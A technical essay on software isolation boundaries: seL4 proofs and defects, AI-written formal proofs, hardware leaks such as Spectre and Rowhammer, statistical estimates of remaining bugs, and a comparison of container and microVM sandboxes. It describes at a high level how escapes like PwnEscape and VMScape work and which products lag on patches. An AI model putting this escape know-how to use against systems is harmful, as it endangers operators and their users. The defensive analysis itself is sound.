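The theorems also require a correct setup. For example, the integrity theorem doesn't protect two programs from each other if the system's designer gave each of them write access to the other's memory. Some configurations include a verified program that sets up the capabilities from a written description.

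A server can use an IOMMU to restrict its devices' memory access. The IOMMU translates the addresses devices use, much as page tables do for programs. But none of seL4's verified configurations includes it.

The boot assumption also depends on firmware, which runs before any kernel, and a proof about a kernel can't rule out firmware flaws. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines.

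### Defects found since 2009

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. It also reports small defects in every class of unverified code. The release notes give several examples:

| Release | Flaw | Verified configurations affected? |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0.0 (2024) | kernel crash in multicore virtualization on Arm | no |
| 14.0.0 (2025) | kernel crash in x86 virtualization, present since version 4.0.0 | no |
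| 16.0.0 (2026) | escape from an x86 virtual machine to the kernel | no |
| 16.0.0 (2026) | kernel crash when clearing caches on 32-bit Arm | yes |
| 16.0.0 (2026) | one register leaks between threads in Arm's virtualization mode | yes |

The escape let an attacker run any code in kernel mode, but it required both a malicious guest and a malicious virtual machine monitor. The two flaws that affected verified configurations were in cache maintenance and thread switching, operations that the proofs assume to be correct. The cache flaw was rated critical because a program with enough capabilities could crash the whole system. The standard frameworks for building seL4 systems don't give their components those capabilities.

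These flaws are outside the proof, but they can still crash a machine. The claim of zero defects is also narrower than it sounds. If the proof is sound, any misbehavior must come from a failed assumption or an undesirable rule in the specification, so almost no failure could count against the proved code. Far fewer people have attacked seL4 than Linux, too. Still, the record is impressive, because seL4's proved code has had no buffer overflows or stale pointers, the most common serious bugs in other kernels.

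Auditors can also use the proofs' assumptions to decide where to look, whereas auditors of Linux have no comparable way to exclude most of the kernel. A later 2026 release of seL4, 17.0.0, fixed problems in code that the proofs don't cover, including some that Anthropic had reported.

A fuzzing study of compilers supports the same conclusion. Researchers used Csmith, which generates random C programs, to look for cases where a compiler produced the wrong machine code. They tested CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, for about six CPU-years and found none of the errors in its verified middle stages that they had found in every other compiler they tested. The few they found in earlier versions of CompCert were in parts without a proof.

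### A verified core inside KVM

SeKVM, which researchers at Columbia University presented in 2021, applies formal verification to an existing hypervisor, KVM. The researchers moved the code that controls access to guests' memory and registers into a core of about 3,800 lines, and proved that this core protects each virtual machine's data. The rest of KVM and the host's Linux kernel run with fewer privileges, outside the trusted computing base. Unlike the seL4 proofs, this proof covers multicore Arm processors.

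On such a machine, an attacker could use a flaw like PwnEscape to take control of the host's Linux kernel, but couldn't read the other guests' private memory. The attacker could read any disk or network data that the guests hadn't encrypted, and could stop a guest from running. SeKVM's guarantee is narrower than a correctness proof for all of KVM, but it requires verifying far less code.

### Proofs written by AI

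Proofs have become much easier to write. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the researchers converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, so that a test that tried many inputs became a claim about every input up to 64 megabytes. Claude then proved that none of these inputs made the program fail. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's in 2009. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including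 a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat.

Most of these guarantees are weaker than seL4's, because they wouldn't rule out a logic flaw like Copy Fail. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows the published standard.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program, covering a Linux process from start to finish, including its standard C library. AI models worked on the proof with guidance from experts.

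Neither result comes close to a proof for a kernel like Linux. Anthropic's proofs don't cover multithreading, for example, but a kernel does many things at once. Someone would also have to specify what Linux should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification and choosing the right assumptions become the bottleneck. Small cores like SeKVM's are more realistic targets, because a short rule such as "no guest can read another's memory" captures most of what matters.

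### The code above a small kernel

Skeptics object that a microkernel moves the risk elsewhere. A system still needs drivers, file systems and network code, and seL4 includes none of them. Anjana Rajan, a keynote speaker, argues in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that a system can remain unpredictable even if each component behaves exactly as proven.

Heiser replies that seL4 limits what a faulty component can damage. In LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, each driver and service runs in its own process with only the capabilities it needs. The components are also small. One Ethernet driver has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. If a device has only a Linux driver, LionsOS can run that driver in a virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the system.

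This works well for components that don't need to trust each other, but less well for shared services. If two customers store files through one file server, a bug in that server can reveal one customer's files to the other without breaking any of the kernel's rules. LionsOS also relies on an IOMMU to confine devices, and the kernel proofs don't cover the IOMMU.

Heiser's group has begun work on the shared parts. Early tests suggest that automated tools can verify components of under 500 lines. In March, Trustworthy Systems (2026) announced a grant to connect proofs about such components to seL4's specification, as part of a plan to verify all of LionsOS. But LionsOS is for embedded systems with a fixed set of components, so verifying it wouldn't provide a verified replacement for a general-purpose server or a browser.

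### Leaks and errors in the hardware

Speculative execution can leak data even if all the software is correct. To save time, a processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts executing the instructions on that path. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded instructions may have loaded data into the cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can detect this by timing its own memory accesses.

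A kernel may correctly check that an index is inside an array before using it, but the processor can predict that the check will pass and briefly read a secret value past the array's end. If the next instruction uses that value to choose a memory address, the cache keeps a trace of it. This is the basis of Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018 together with Meltdown, a related flaw that let programs read kernel memory. seL4's x86 version received defenses against both, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 releases* lists those defenses as unverified.

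New variants keep appearing. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed VMScape, an attack in which a guest influences the processor's branch predictions while the host is running QEMU. On an AMD Zen 4 processor, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second. Linux's developers responded by having the kernel clear the record of past branches before returning from a guest to QEMU, which slows the system somewhat.

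A more general defense is time protection, in which the kernel clears shared hardware state or divides it between programs. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports on work to verify time protection for seL4. Such a proof would need a processor that lets the kernel control all the relevant state.

Rowhammer changes data instead of leaking it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows. If a program accesses one row often enough, it can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip bits there, even if it has no right to access them. Page tables are stored in the same memory, so one flipped bit can map a program's address to a page that doesn't belong to that program.

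Google researchers used Rowhammer bit flips in 2015 to gain control of the Linux kernel from an ordinary process. Manufacturers have since added defenses, but in 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 of the newer DDR5 modules it tested, all made by SK Hynix. Its fastest attack gained root access in 109 seconds. Speculative execution mainly threatens confidentiality, but Rowhammer can undermine every seL4 theorem, because they all assume that memory keeps what the kernel stores in it. Heiser says "all bets are off" if an attacker can make the hardware misbehave in this way.

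### Fuzzing the processor

Fuzzers can find flaws in processors too, but a processor has no source code that outsiders can instrument, and it rarely crashes when it malfunctions. Tavis Ormandy of Google worked around both problems and in 2023 disclosed Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors.

Ormandy generated random programs and used the processor's performance counters, which record events such as mispredictions, in place of code coverage. To detect bugs, Ormandy ran each program twice, the second time with added instructions that forced the processor to finish each step before starting the next. The added instructions should affect only the program's speed, so different final results revealed a bug.

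Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD processors, involved the large registers that programs use to copy and compare text. To clear the upper half of such a register, the processor only marked it as zero and freed the storage behind it. If the processor had done this after wrongly guessing which instructions came next, it removed the mark, but by then the storage could hold another program's data. An attacker could read about 30 kb a second from each core, including data from other virtual machines. AMD fixed this with an update to the processor's microcode, its internal instructions.

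Ormandy's oracle wouldn't detect Spectre, because Spectre leaves the final results correct and leaks the secret only through the cache. Revizor, which Oleksenko and colleagues presented in 2022, looks for this kind of leak. It compares the processor's behavior with a contract, a model of what a program may reveal through its use of the cache. A simple contract might allow a program to reveal the addresses it accesses on the path it takes, but nothing from a path the processor wrongly guessed.

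Revizor runs a short random program with many different inputs and compares the cache traces left by inputs that should be indistinguishable under the contract. If the traces differ, the processor has leaked information that the contract doesn't allow. On Intel processors, Revizor rediscovered Spectre and several other known leaks without being programmed to look for them, and it also found new variants.

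At first it tested programs that ran within a single protection domain. In 2025, a team that included Oleksenko extended it to test the boundaries between programs and the kernel and between virtual machines. It found four new leaks on six x86 processors and raised only two false alarms. AMD released microcode for the more serious leaks in July 2025.

Like other fuzzers, Revizor finds only the leaks that its test programs trigger and its measurements detect. A clean result also applies only to the processor models tested, but a cloud company may run the same hypervisor on many generations of hardware.

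## What a steady flow of bugs says about those that remain

The number of bugs that people find in a year depends on how many exist, how fast developers add new ones and how good the search is. So neither a steady flow of discoveries nor a lack of them directly shows how many bugs remain.

### The same yield from different stocks

Suppose developers add 100 bugs a year to a program and testers find 100 a year. If a bug lasts a month on average before someone finds it, the program contains about eight bugs at any time. If it lasts ten years, the program contains 1,000. Testers find the same number of bugs each year in both cases.

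The number of bugs in a program equals the rate at which new ones arrive times their mean lifetime. If a program gains 100 bugs a year and each lasts ten years, it contains the bugs added in the last ten years, or about 1,000. The rule assumes that bugs arrive and are removed at roughly constant rates.

A steady yield therefore doesn't reveal the size of the stock, but other evidence can help explain where the yield comes from:

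| Main reason for the yield | Ages of the bugs found | Same tool on unchanged code | Findings of different tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large stock of old bugs | many old | yield falls slowly | little overlap |
| New bugs arriving | mostly recent | yield soon dries up | much overlap |
| Better search | many old | old tool finds little | new tool finds what the old one missed |

In practice, all three usually contribute.

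### How old Linux bugs are

When Linux developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line that names the change that introduced it. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) used these lines to measure the time from introduction to fix for 125,183 bugs. The mean was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years.

About 11,000 of the bugs entered the kernel in 2022. Multiplying this by the mean lifetime gives a stock of roughly 23,000 bugs. The true number is probably higher, since only 28% of the commits that mention a fix have a proper "Fixes:" line. If all the others fixed bugs with the same average lifetime, the stock would be over 80,000, but many of them surely did something else. The mean lifetime is also too low, because it leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. Most of these bugs are no use to an attacker, so the 948 exploitable flaws in OpenAI's October run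 easily fit a stock of this size.

Of the bugs fixed in 2024 and 2025, 60% were at most about two years old, so much of the steady flow comes from recently introduced bugs. But 18% were between five and ten years old, and another 6.5% were more than ten years old. Fixes can also introduce bugs. In 2006, a developer fixing a deadlock in the kernel's packet filter introduced a memory leak that lasted 19 years. Reproducing it required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes.

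Developers seem to find new bugs faster than they used to. Among the bugs Qu could date, developers found 31% of those from 2014 within a year of their introduction, and 69% of those from 2022. The second figure will fall as more bugs from 2022 turn up, to about 51% if there are another 4,000. Qu's figure for 2010 is 0%, almost certainly because so few fixes had the "Fixes:" line at that time.

Security flaws may last longer than other bugs. Kees Cook's *Security bug lifetime* (2016) cites a 2010 analysis by Jon Corbet, which found that security flaws stayed in the kernel for about five years on average. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured vulnerability lifetimes in 11 open-source projects. TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* gives the average as four years, with about two years for Chromium and seven for the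 encryption library OpenSSL.

According to the study's abstract, the introduction of fuzzers did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities. But it is hard to judge fuzzing by lifetimes, because a tool that starts finding very old bugs raises the average age of fixed bugs even as it improves the code. For example, Qu's average was 2.8 years for bugs fixed in 2025, compared with 2.1 years for the whole period.

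### The chance that the next input finds a new bug

A fuzzer's records can be used to estimate the chance that its next input will reveal a new bug. Suppose it has run *n* inputs, and *f*₁ is the number of bugs that exactly one input triggered. If we pick one of those inputs at random, the chance that it triggered a bug none of the others did is *f*₁/*n*. The next input the fuzzer generates is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with *n* other inputs instead of *n* − 1, so its chance of revealing a new bug is also about *f*₁/*n*.

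The same result follows from algebra. If each input has a chance *p*ᵢ of triggering bug *i*, the chance that the next input reveals a new bug is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ over all bugs. The expected value of *f*₁ is the sum of *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by *n* gives the first sum, except that each term lacks one factor of 1 − *p*ᵢ, which is nearly 1 for a rare bug.

This is the Good-Turing estimate. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing by borrowing methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. It treats each input as a captured animal and each bug as a species. If many species appear only once in a sample, the sample probably missed others. Böhme tested such estimates on six programs that AFL had fuzzed for a total of 8.2 months, counting execution paths as species. The errors were fairly small and shrank as the fuzzer ran more inputs.

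For example, suppose a fuzzer runs a billion inputs and finds 40 bugs, 12 of them only once. The chance that the next input triggers a new bug is about 12 in a billion, or one in 83 million. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer should find its next new bug in about 23 hours.

The chance that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug doesn't determine how many bugs are left. A 12-in-a-billion chance could come from a single bug, or from 12,000 bugs that each have a one-in-a-trillion chance of being triggered.

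### What a run without crashes rules out

If a fuzzer has found nothing, *f*₁ is zero and so is the estimate, which is too optimistic. An upper bound is more useful. If each input has a chance *p* of causing a crash, the chance that none of *n* inputs causes one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*⁻ᵖⁿ. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* inputs without a crash, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*.

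If a fuzzer runs a billion inputs without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is about three in a billion. If that were the true rate, a second run of the same length would have a 95% chance of at least one crash, so the bound is weak evidence that a much longer run would be clean.

Böhme gives the example of a client who wants each input to have at most a one in 100 million chance of finding a vulnerability. Under the 3/*n* rule, the fuzzer would have to run 300 million inputs without finding one, which takes three and a half days at 1,000 a second.

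The rule also assumes that *p* stays the same, but in coverage-guided fuzzing it can rise. In the toy program that crashes on "ok", no single change to "zz" can cause a crash, but once the fuzzer has saved "oz", a single change is enough. Clean runs from before "oz" was saved give no information about the chance of a crash afterwards. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias and develops estimators that deal with it.

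It also helps to track whether the fuzzer is still reaching new code. In the slides *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme distinguish the chance that the next input finds a new bug from the chance that it finds anything new, including coverage. The second can't be smaller than the first. If a billion inputs include 500 that each took a path no other input took, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about one in two million. The fuzzer is then still finding new paths, and its chance of causing a crash may still rise. But a lack of new paths doesn't rule out bugs on paths the fuzzer has already taken, such as an overflow that needs an unusually long name.

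### Attackers who choose other inputs

Good-Turing estimates and the 3/*n* bound both describe the inputs that one fuzzer generates. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that the estimate applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer.

An attacker who reads the code may choose completely different inputs from a fuzzer's. For example, a fuzzer sending random bytes would almost never guess the name of the device mapper's control file. If a bug could be reached only by using that name, a billion clean inputs would correctly show that the fuzzer was very unlikely to hit it. But that bound wouldn't apply to an attacker who had read the driver and could type the name on the first try.

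Even enormous fuzzing runs don't solve this problem. Böhme reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service was running about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 projects. That is an average of up to 200 billion per project, so a day without a bug would put the upper bound on the chance that the next input finds one as low as 1.5 in 100 billion. Years later, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed in libraries tested by OSS-Fuzz.

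### The cost of each further bug

Running the same fuzzer on more machines has quickly diminishing returns. Suppose random inputs trigger one of a program's bugs once in a million tries, another once in ten million, another once in 100 million, and so on. Finding each new bug then takes about ten times as many inputs as finding the one before.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found such a pattern in real programs. They ran two fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To simulate more machines, they rescaled the results, for example by treating six hours on one machine as 45 minutes on eight.

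LibFuzzer took 5 hours and 40 minutes to find a set of known vulnerabilities, and would have found them in under a minute with 512 times as many machines. But finding additional vulnerabilities in a fixed time took exponentially more machines. In one set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a linear fit of extra vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation. Coverage followed a similar pattern in most programs but grew even more slowly in some. In 45 minutes, 64 machines covered no more of the network analyzer Wireshark than eight did.

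Böhme and Falk describe a hypothetical case in which Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs. Google then uses 100 times as many machines for a month and finds five critical bugs. After it fixes them, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month.

These estimates are optimistic in one respect, because the simulation ignores the work of coordinating the machines. The programs were mostly parsers and libraries, not kernels. Still, SyzRetrospector's small kernel experiment is consistent with the first part of the result. With four times as many virtual machines, it found most of the same bugs almost four times as fast.

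If the pattern also holds for kernels, a fuzzer that found 50 bugs in unchanged code between day 1 and day 10 would need until day 100 to find another 50, and until day 1,000 to find 50 more. In that case, an unchanged fuzzer testing the same code could hardly have kept up syzbot's rate for years, so much of syzbot's yield must come from new kernel code or from improvements to the fuzzer that let it reach old bugs.

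A fuzzer that seems to have stopped making progress can also speed up again. Böhme and Falk noticed coverage of the XML library libxml2 rising unexpectedly, so they extended its AFL runs to three months. They found two phases, each close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale but with different slopes. Extrapolating from the first phase would have predicted the second badly.

### Estimating the stock from two searches

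If two people search the same code independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total number of bugs. Suppose the first finds *n*₁ bugs, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* bugs are on both lists. The second searcher has then found a share *m*/*n*₁ of the first searcher's bugs. If those bugs are typical, the second searcher has also found about that share of all *N* bugs, so *n*₂/*N* ≈ *m*/*n*₁. This gives *N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

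The overlap between two separate searches gives an estimate of how many bugs remain. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many of those they catch again. If one search finds 60 bugs and the other finds 50, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. Together the searches have found 95 different bugs, so about 105 remain.

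The estimate is too low if both searchers tend to miss the same kinds of bugs. Suppose the program also contains 800 bugs that neither can detect. Their lists would not change, so they would still estimate 200, although the true total is 1,000.

The estimate is also too low if some bugs are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 100 easy bugs, which each searcher has a 50% chance of finding, and 900 hard ones with a 2% chance. Each searcher finds about 68 bugs, and about 25 appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is then about 180 instead of 1,000. But if one searcher concentrates on drivers and the other on filesystems, they will find few of the same bugs and the estimate will be too high.

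### More reports and more duplicates in 2026

In 2026, the Linux kernel's security list was getting duplicate reports every day for the first time, with different people finding the same bug, possibly using slightly different tools. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps to handle the reports, said that the list had received two or three a week two years earlier (quoted in Willison, 2026). This rose to about ten a week over the following year, but the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. Since the start of 2026, the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and it needed more maintainers to handle them.

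Capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of the total number of bugs from the rate of duplicate reports. Suppose the list received seven reports a day for 90 days, or 630 in all, and one a day matched an earlier report. If someone divided the 630 at random into two groups of 315, about half of the 90 matching pairs would have one report in each group. The estimate would be 315 × 315 / 45, or about 2,200 bugs. With three duplicates a day instead of one, it would be about 735.

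Neither number is a reliable estimate of the kernel's remaining flaws. Tarreau didn't say how many duplicates arrived each day, and that uncertainty alone can change the result by a factor of three. Many reporters probably used the same few AI models on the same popular parts of the kernel, which would produce duplicates even if the rest of the code had many more bugs. But once developers fix a bug, people stop reporting it, which makes duplicates rarer and the estimate higher. At most, the duplicates suggest that people were starting to work through the bugs that the current tools found easily.

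Tarreau suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and hoped this was clearing a long backlog. Replying to his comment on LWN, the reader rgmoore (2026, *Significant raise of reports*) pointed out that developers would also have to examine new code just as closely before adding it to the kernel, or new bugs would replace the old ones.

### Whether bug-finding uses up the bugs

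Researchers were arguing in the 2000s about whether finding bugs noticeably reduces the number left. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla examined vulnerability reports for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If each release had a fixed stock of vulnerabilities that was being used up, the rate of new reports should have fallen over time, but none of the four showed a statistically significant trend. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, and reports clearly declined only for the 1999 group.

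This mattered because publishing a vulnerability has a cost. Some users don't install the fix, and attackers can use the announcement to attack them. In Rescorla's simplified model, disclosure pays off only if

*p*(*C*private + *C*public) > *C*public

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the same vulnerability, *C*private is the damage from secret attacks before disclosure, and *C*public is the damage afterwards. If *p* is 10%, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. If the stock of vulnerabilities is large and hardly shrinks, two people would rarely find the same one, so *p* would be small.

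Rescorla could not rule out that the stock of vulnerabilities stayed constant, but the data did not show that it did. Each system had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities, spread over several years, so random variation could have hidden a real decline. Rescorla also had to use lists of affected versions, which were often incomplete, to infer when each vulnerability first appeared.

Ozment and Schechter had better dates in *Milk or Wine*. They traced 140 vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD through its source code over seven and a half years. To separate old vulnerabilities from newly introduced ones, they looked at the 87 already present in the first version they studied. Reports of these fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. When they divided the period into eighths, the uncertainty was too great to establish a trend, which supports the suspicion that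 Rescorla had too little data.

The decline was slow. Half of the old vulnerabilities that people reported lasted at least 2.6 years from the start of the study. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted well implied that people had found about 68% of the old vulnerabilities, which would leave around 40.

The OpenBSD study had no measure of how hard people had searched for vulnerabilities, so part of the decline in reports may reflect waning interest. Effort matters in other projects. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes in Mozilla's software and Apache Tomcat, a web server. OpenBSD's developers also gave security unusually high priority, so the decline seen there may not carry over to other systems.

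In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell from release to release. New code was no safer than before, so the improvement came from fixing old code. The researchers warn that the latest releases look safer than they are, because people had had less time to find their vulnerabilities.

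*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a more extreme possibility, that vulnerabilities are dense in the mathematical sense. Fractions are dense because there is always another between any two. If vulnerabilities were like this, nobody could find them all. The OpenBSD results suggest that in old, rarely changed code, vulnerabilities do become harder to find as more are found, at least with the methods of the time.

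The duplicate bug reports of 2026 weaken Rescorla's argument against disclosure. If several people report the same kernel bug within days, an attacker with similar tools has probably found it too, or soon will. In that case *p* is high, and keeping the bug secret protects users only briefly.

### Why a new kind of search restarts the curve

All these estimates depend on which bugs a search can find. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which a fuzzer can detect 300, and developers have fixed 290 of those. The fuzzer now finds almost nothing new, and its Good-Turing estimate correctly indicates that it will find little more. Suppose a new tool can detect 500 of the original 1,000, including 150 of the fuzzer's 300. Developers have already fixed about 145 of these 500, which leaves about 355 for the new tool to find. Bug reports then rise sharply even though developers have added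 no new bugs.

A new oracle can have the same effect without any new inputs. If testers add a check for uninitialized memory, inputs the fuzzer saved years ago may start producing errors. New system-call descriptions can also expose old bugs, as Bursey and colleagues found with syzbot.

Kernel reports rose from two or three a week to five or ten a day in about two years, at least an elevenfold increase. Developers surely didn't start adding vulnerabilities at eleven times the old rate, so better tools, and more people using them, must account for most of it. Similarly, Firefox's known vulnerabilities per line of code were falling in the data up to 2020, but Mozilla's AI search in 2026 found hundreds more, some old enough to have been in the code throughout the apparent improvement.

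OpenAI's kernel searches in July and October may each have restarted the curve of bug discoveries within a single year. Since the model, the budget and the kernel all changed between the runs, comparing the two totals can't show whether few flaws remain. A better test would be to give two different models of similar strength the same version of the kernel and count the flaws that both find. If there were few, the kernel would probably contain many more flaws than either model found. If there were many, few flaws that such models can detect would be left, but models trained on similar data could still miss the same ones.

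## What the cases share and how far people rely on each boundary

Operators can't use estimates of the bugs left in one program to choose which boundary to put hostile code behind, so the table compares six boundaries. It includes gVisor because gVisor runs hostile code without giving it a virtual machine or direct access to the host's kernel.

| Boundary | Code that hostile input can reach | Language | Who tests it | Worst flaw shown | What it still trusts |
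|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux container | most of the host kernel's system calls | C, a little Rust | syzbot, AI companies, kernelCTF | root on the host, by hundreds of routes | the whole host kernel |
| gVisor | the Sentry, and the host calls it makes | Go | syzkaller, with public results | renaming files on the host (2018) | the Sentry and the host's kernel |
| QEMU on KVM | emulated devices, KVM, host networking | C | syzbot, academic fuzzers, kvmCTF | full escape (Januscape) | the host's kernel |
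| Firecracker | a few devices, KVM, host networking | Rust, with C in the host's kernel | no public fuzzer; Vercel's challenge | root on the host in a lab (PwnEscape) | the host's kernel |
| Browser process sandbox | messages to privileged processes, allowed system calls | mostly C and C++ | ClusterFuzz, Mozilla, AI companies, contests | escapes in real attacks | the main process and the system's kernel |
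| seL4 | the kernel's own calls | C, some assembly | a proof, plus audits and tests | kernel crash in a verified configuration, escape in an unverified one | hardware, assembly, boot code |

The worst flaw shown for each boundary depends on how much effort people have put into attacking it, as well as on how well it is built. People have attacked Linux for decades with large budgets, whereas the gVisor entry comes from the short public record that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined.

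### Features that go with fewer escapes

The evidence is strongest for keeping hostile code away from the host's kernel. runc, which sets up containers for Docker and Daytona, arranges files and mounts on the kernel that the container shares with the host, so a mistake in runc often lets the container reach the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify 13 of runc's 16 published flaws as escapes, compared with one of seven for gVisor.

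A small attack surface also seems to help, but the evidence is weaker. In the two years the study covered, runc had the widest access to the host's kernel and four escape flaws, while gVisor had the fewest exploit-prone features within reach and no escape flaws. Firecracker doesn't fit the pattern, because it had two escape flaws despite having the tightest system-call filter.

These counts are too small to rank the engines. If Firecracker and gVisor produced escape flaws at the same rate, two flaws would both be in Firecracker a quarter of the time. Runc had four flaws and gVisor had none, a split that would have a one in 16 chance if their rates were equal. But three of runc's four flaws came out on the same day in November 2025 and were variants of one kind of mistake. Counting those three as one event raises the chance to one in four.

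Memory-safe languages and proofs help too, but only in the code they cover, as PwnEscape and the seL4 escape showed.

### Where nobody has looked

libkrun, the monitor used by a sandbox product called microsandbox, has no published flaws. It also has no public fuzzer, and a search of its code for "fuzz" finds only five matches, all in names related to its graphical interface. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it either. They left it out of their ranking, because a count of zero could mean that there are no bugs, that nobody has searched, or that developers fixed bugs without announcing them. They think it most likely that nobody has searched. The 3/*n* rule gives no upper bound at all when the number of known tests is zero.

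The researchers also found that academic hypervisor fuzzers had concentrated on QEMU and KVM. They found no such study of Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor.

Even in Linux, recent searches have covered only part of the code. OpenAI's October run examined 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). The agents chose the most promising code, so the other 93% probably has fewer exploitable flaws per line. The run doesn't show how many flaws that code has.

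### Two walls and a shared flaw

Operators often put one boundary inside another. If each boundary has a 1 in 100 chance of failing over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that period is 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose there is also a 0.005 probability of a flaw that opens both walls at once. The attacker gets through if that flaw exists, or if it doesn't and both walls fail separately:

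0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

This is 51 times the risk with independent walls, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Making each wall ten times as reliable would reduce the total only from 0.0051 to 0.0050. Halving the chance of the shared flaw would reduce it to 0.0026.

Two boundaries can also fail together without sharing any code, because the same attacker faces both. Suppose one attacker in 100 can break both boundaries and the rest can break neither. Each boundary alone stops 99% of attackers, but the two together still stop only 99%. AI models that are good at finding flaws in many kinds of software may make this more common.

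Each of the usual pairs of layers has something in common:

| Pair of layers | What they share |
|---|---|
| Firecracker's virtual machine and its jailer | the host's kernel |
| gVisor's Sentry and the filter on its host calls | the host's kernel |
| A container and the microVM around it | the processor, and often the same Linux code in both kernels |
| A renderer's restricted view and its system-call filter | the operating system's kernel |
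| V8's heap sandbox and Chrome's process sandbox | mainly the processor and memory |
| A virtual machine on seL4 and the capabilities that confine it | the seL4 kernel and the hardware |

PwnEscape defeated both of Firecracker's layers through the kernel they share, and iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes it as undercutting defense in depth. Using two cloud companies may not provide independent isolation either, because almost every large cloud separates its customers with the same layer of the Linux kernel, according to The Hacker News.

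The number of layers can therefore be misleading. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for seven protections that Linux can place around a sandbox's host process, such as a system-call filter, reduced administrator rights and a limit on the number of processes. By default, gVisor had four, E2B's Firecracker product two, Daytona and the Cloud Hypervisor product one each, and microsandbox none. A single flaw in the host's kernel may defeat all seven at once, though they still help against an attacker who has no such flaw to exploit.

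The researchers inferred from the source code that operators can add the missing protections to the microVM products by changing settings, but they didn't test whether the products would still work. In Daytona, five of the seven protections require changes to the product's code.

### Known flaws on unpatched systems

A fix protects a system only after someone installs it. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released their fixes on the day they announced each flaw, and runc nearly always did too. The longer delays came from the products built on these engines, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in May 2026:

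| Product | Engine | Time since the last engine update | Known engine flaws without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | 0 days, as it follows each release | none |
| Daytona | runc | up to date | none |
| microsandbox | libkrun | updates every one to three months | none published |
| E2B, self-hosted | Firecracker | 399 days | one for at least 44 days, another uncertain |
| E2B, cloud service | Firecracker | not public | unknown |
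| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | more than 471 days | one for at least 90 days, another for at least 7 |

Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, and the hypervisor had 12 releases in that time. The known flaw that could leak host data to a guest had been open for only 90 of those days, and the use-after-free that could lead to an escape for only 7.

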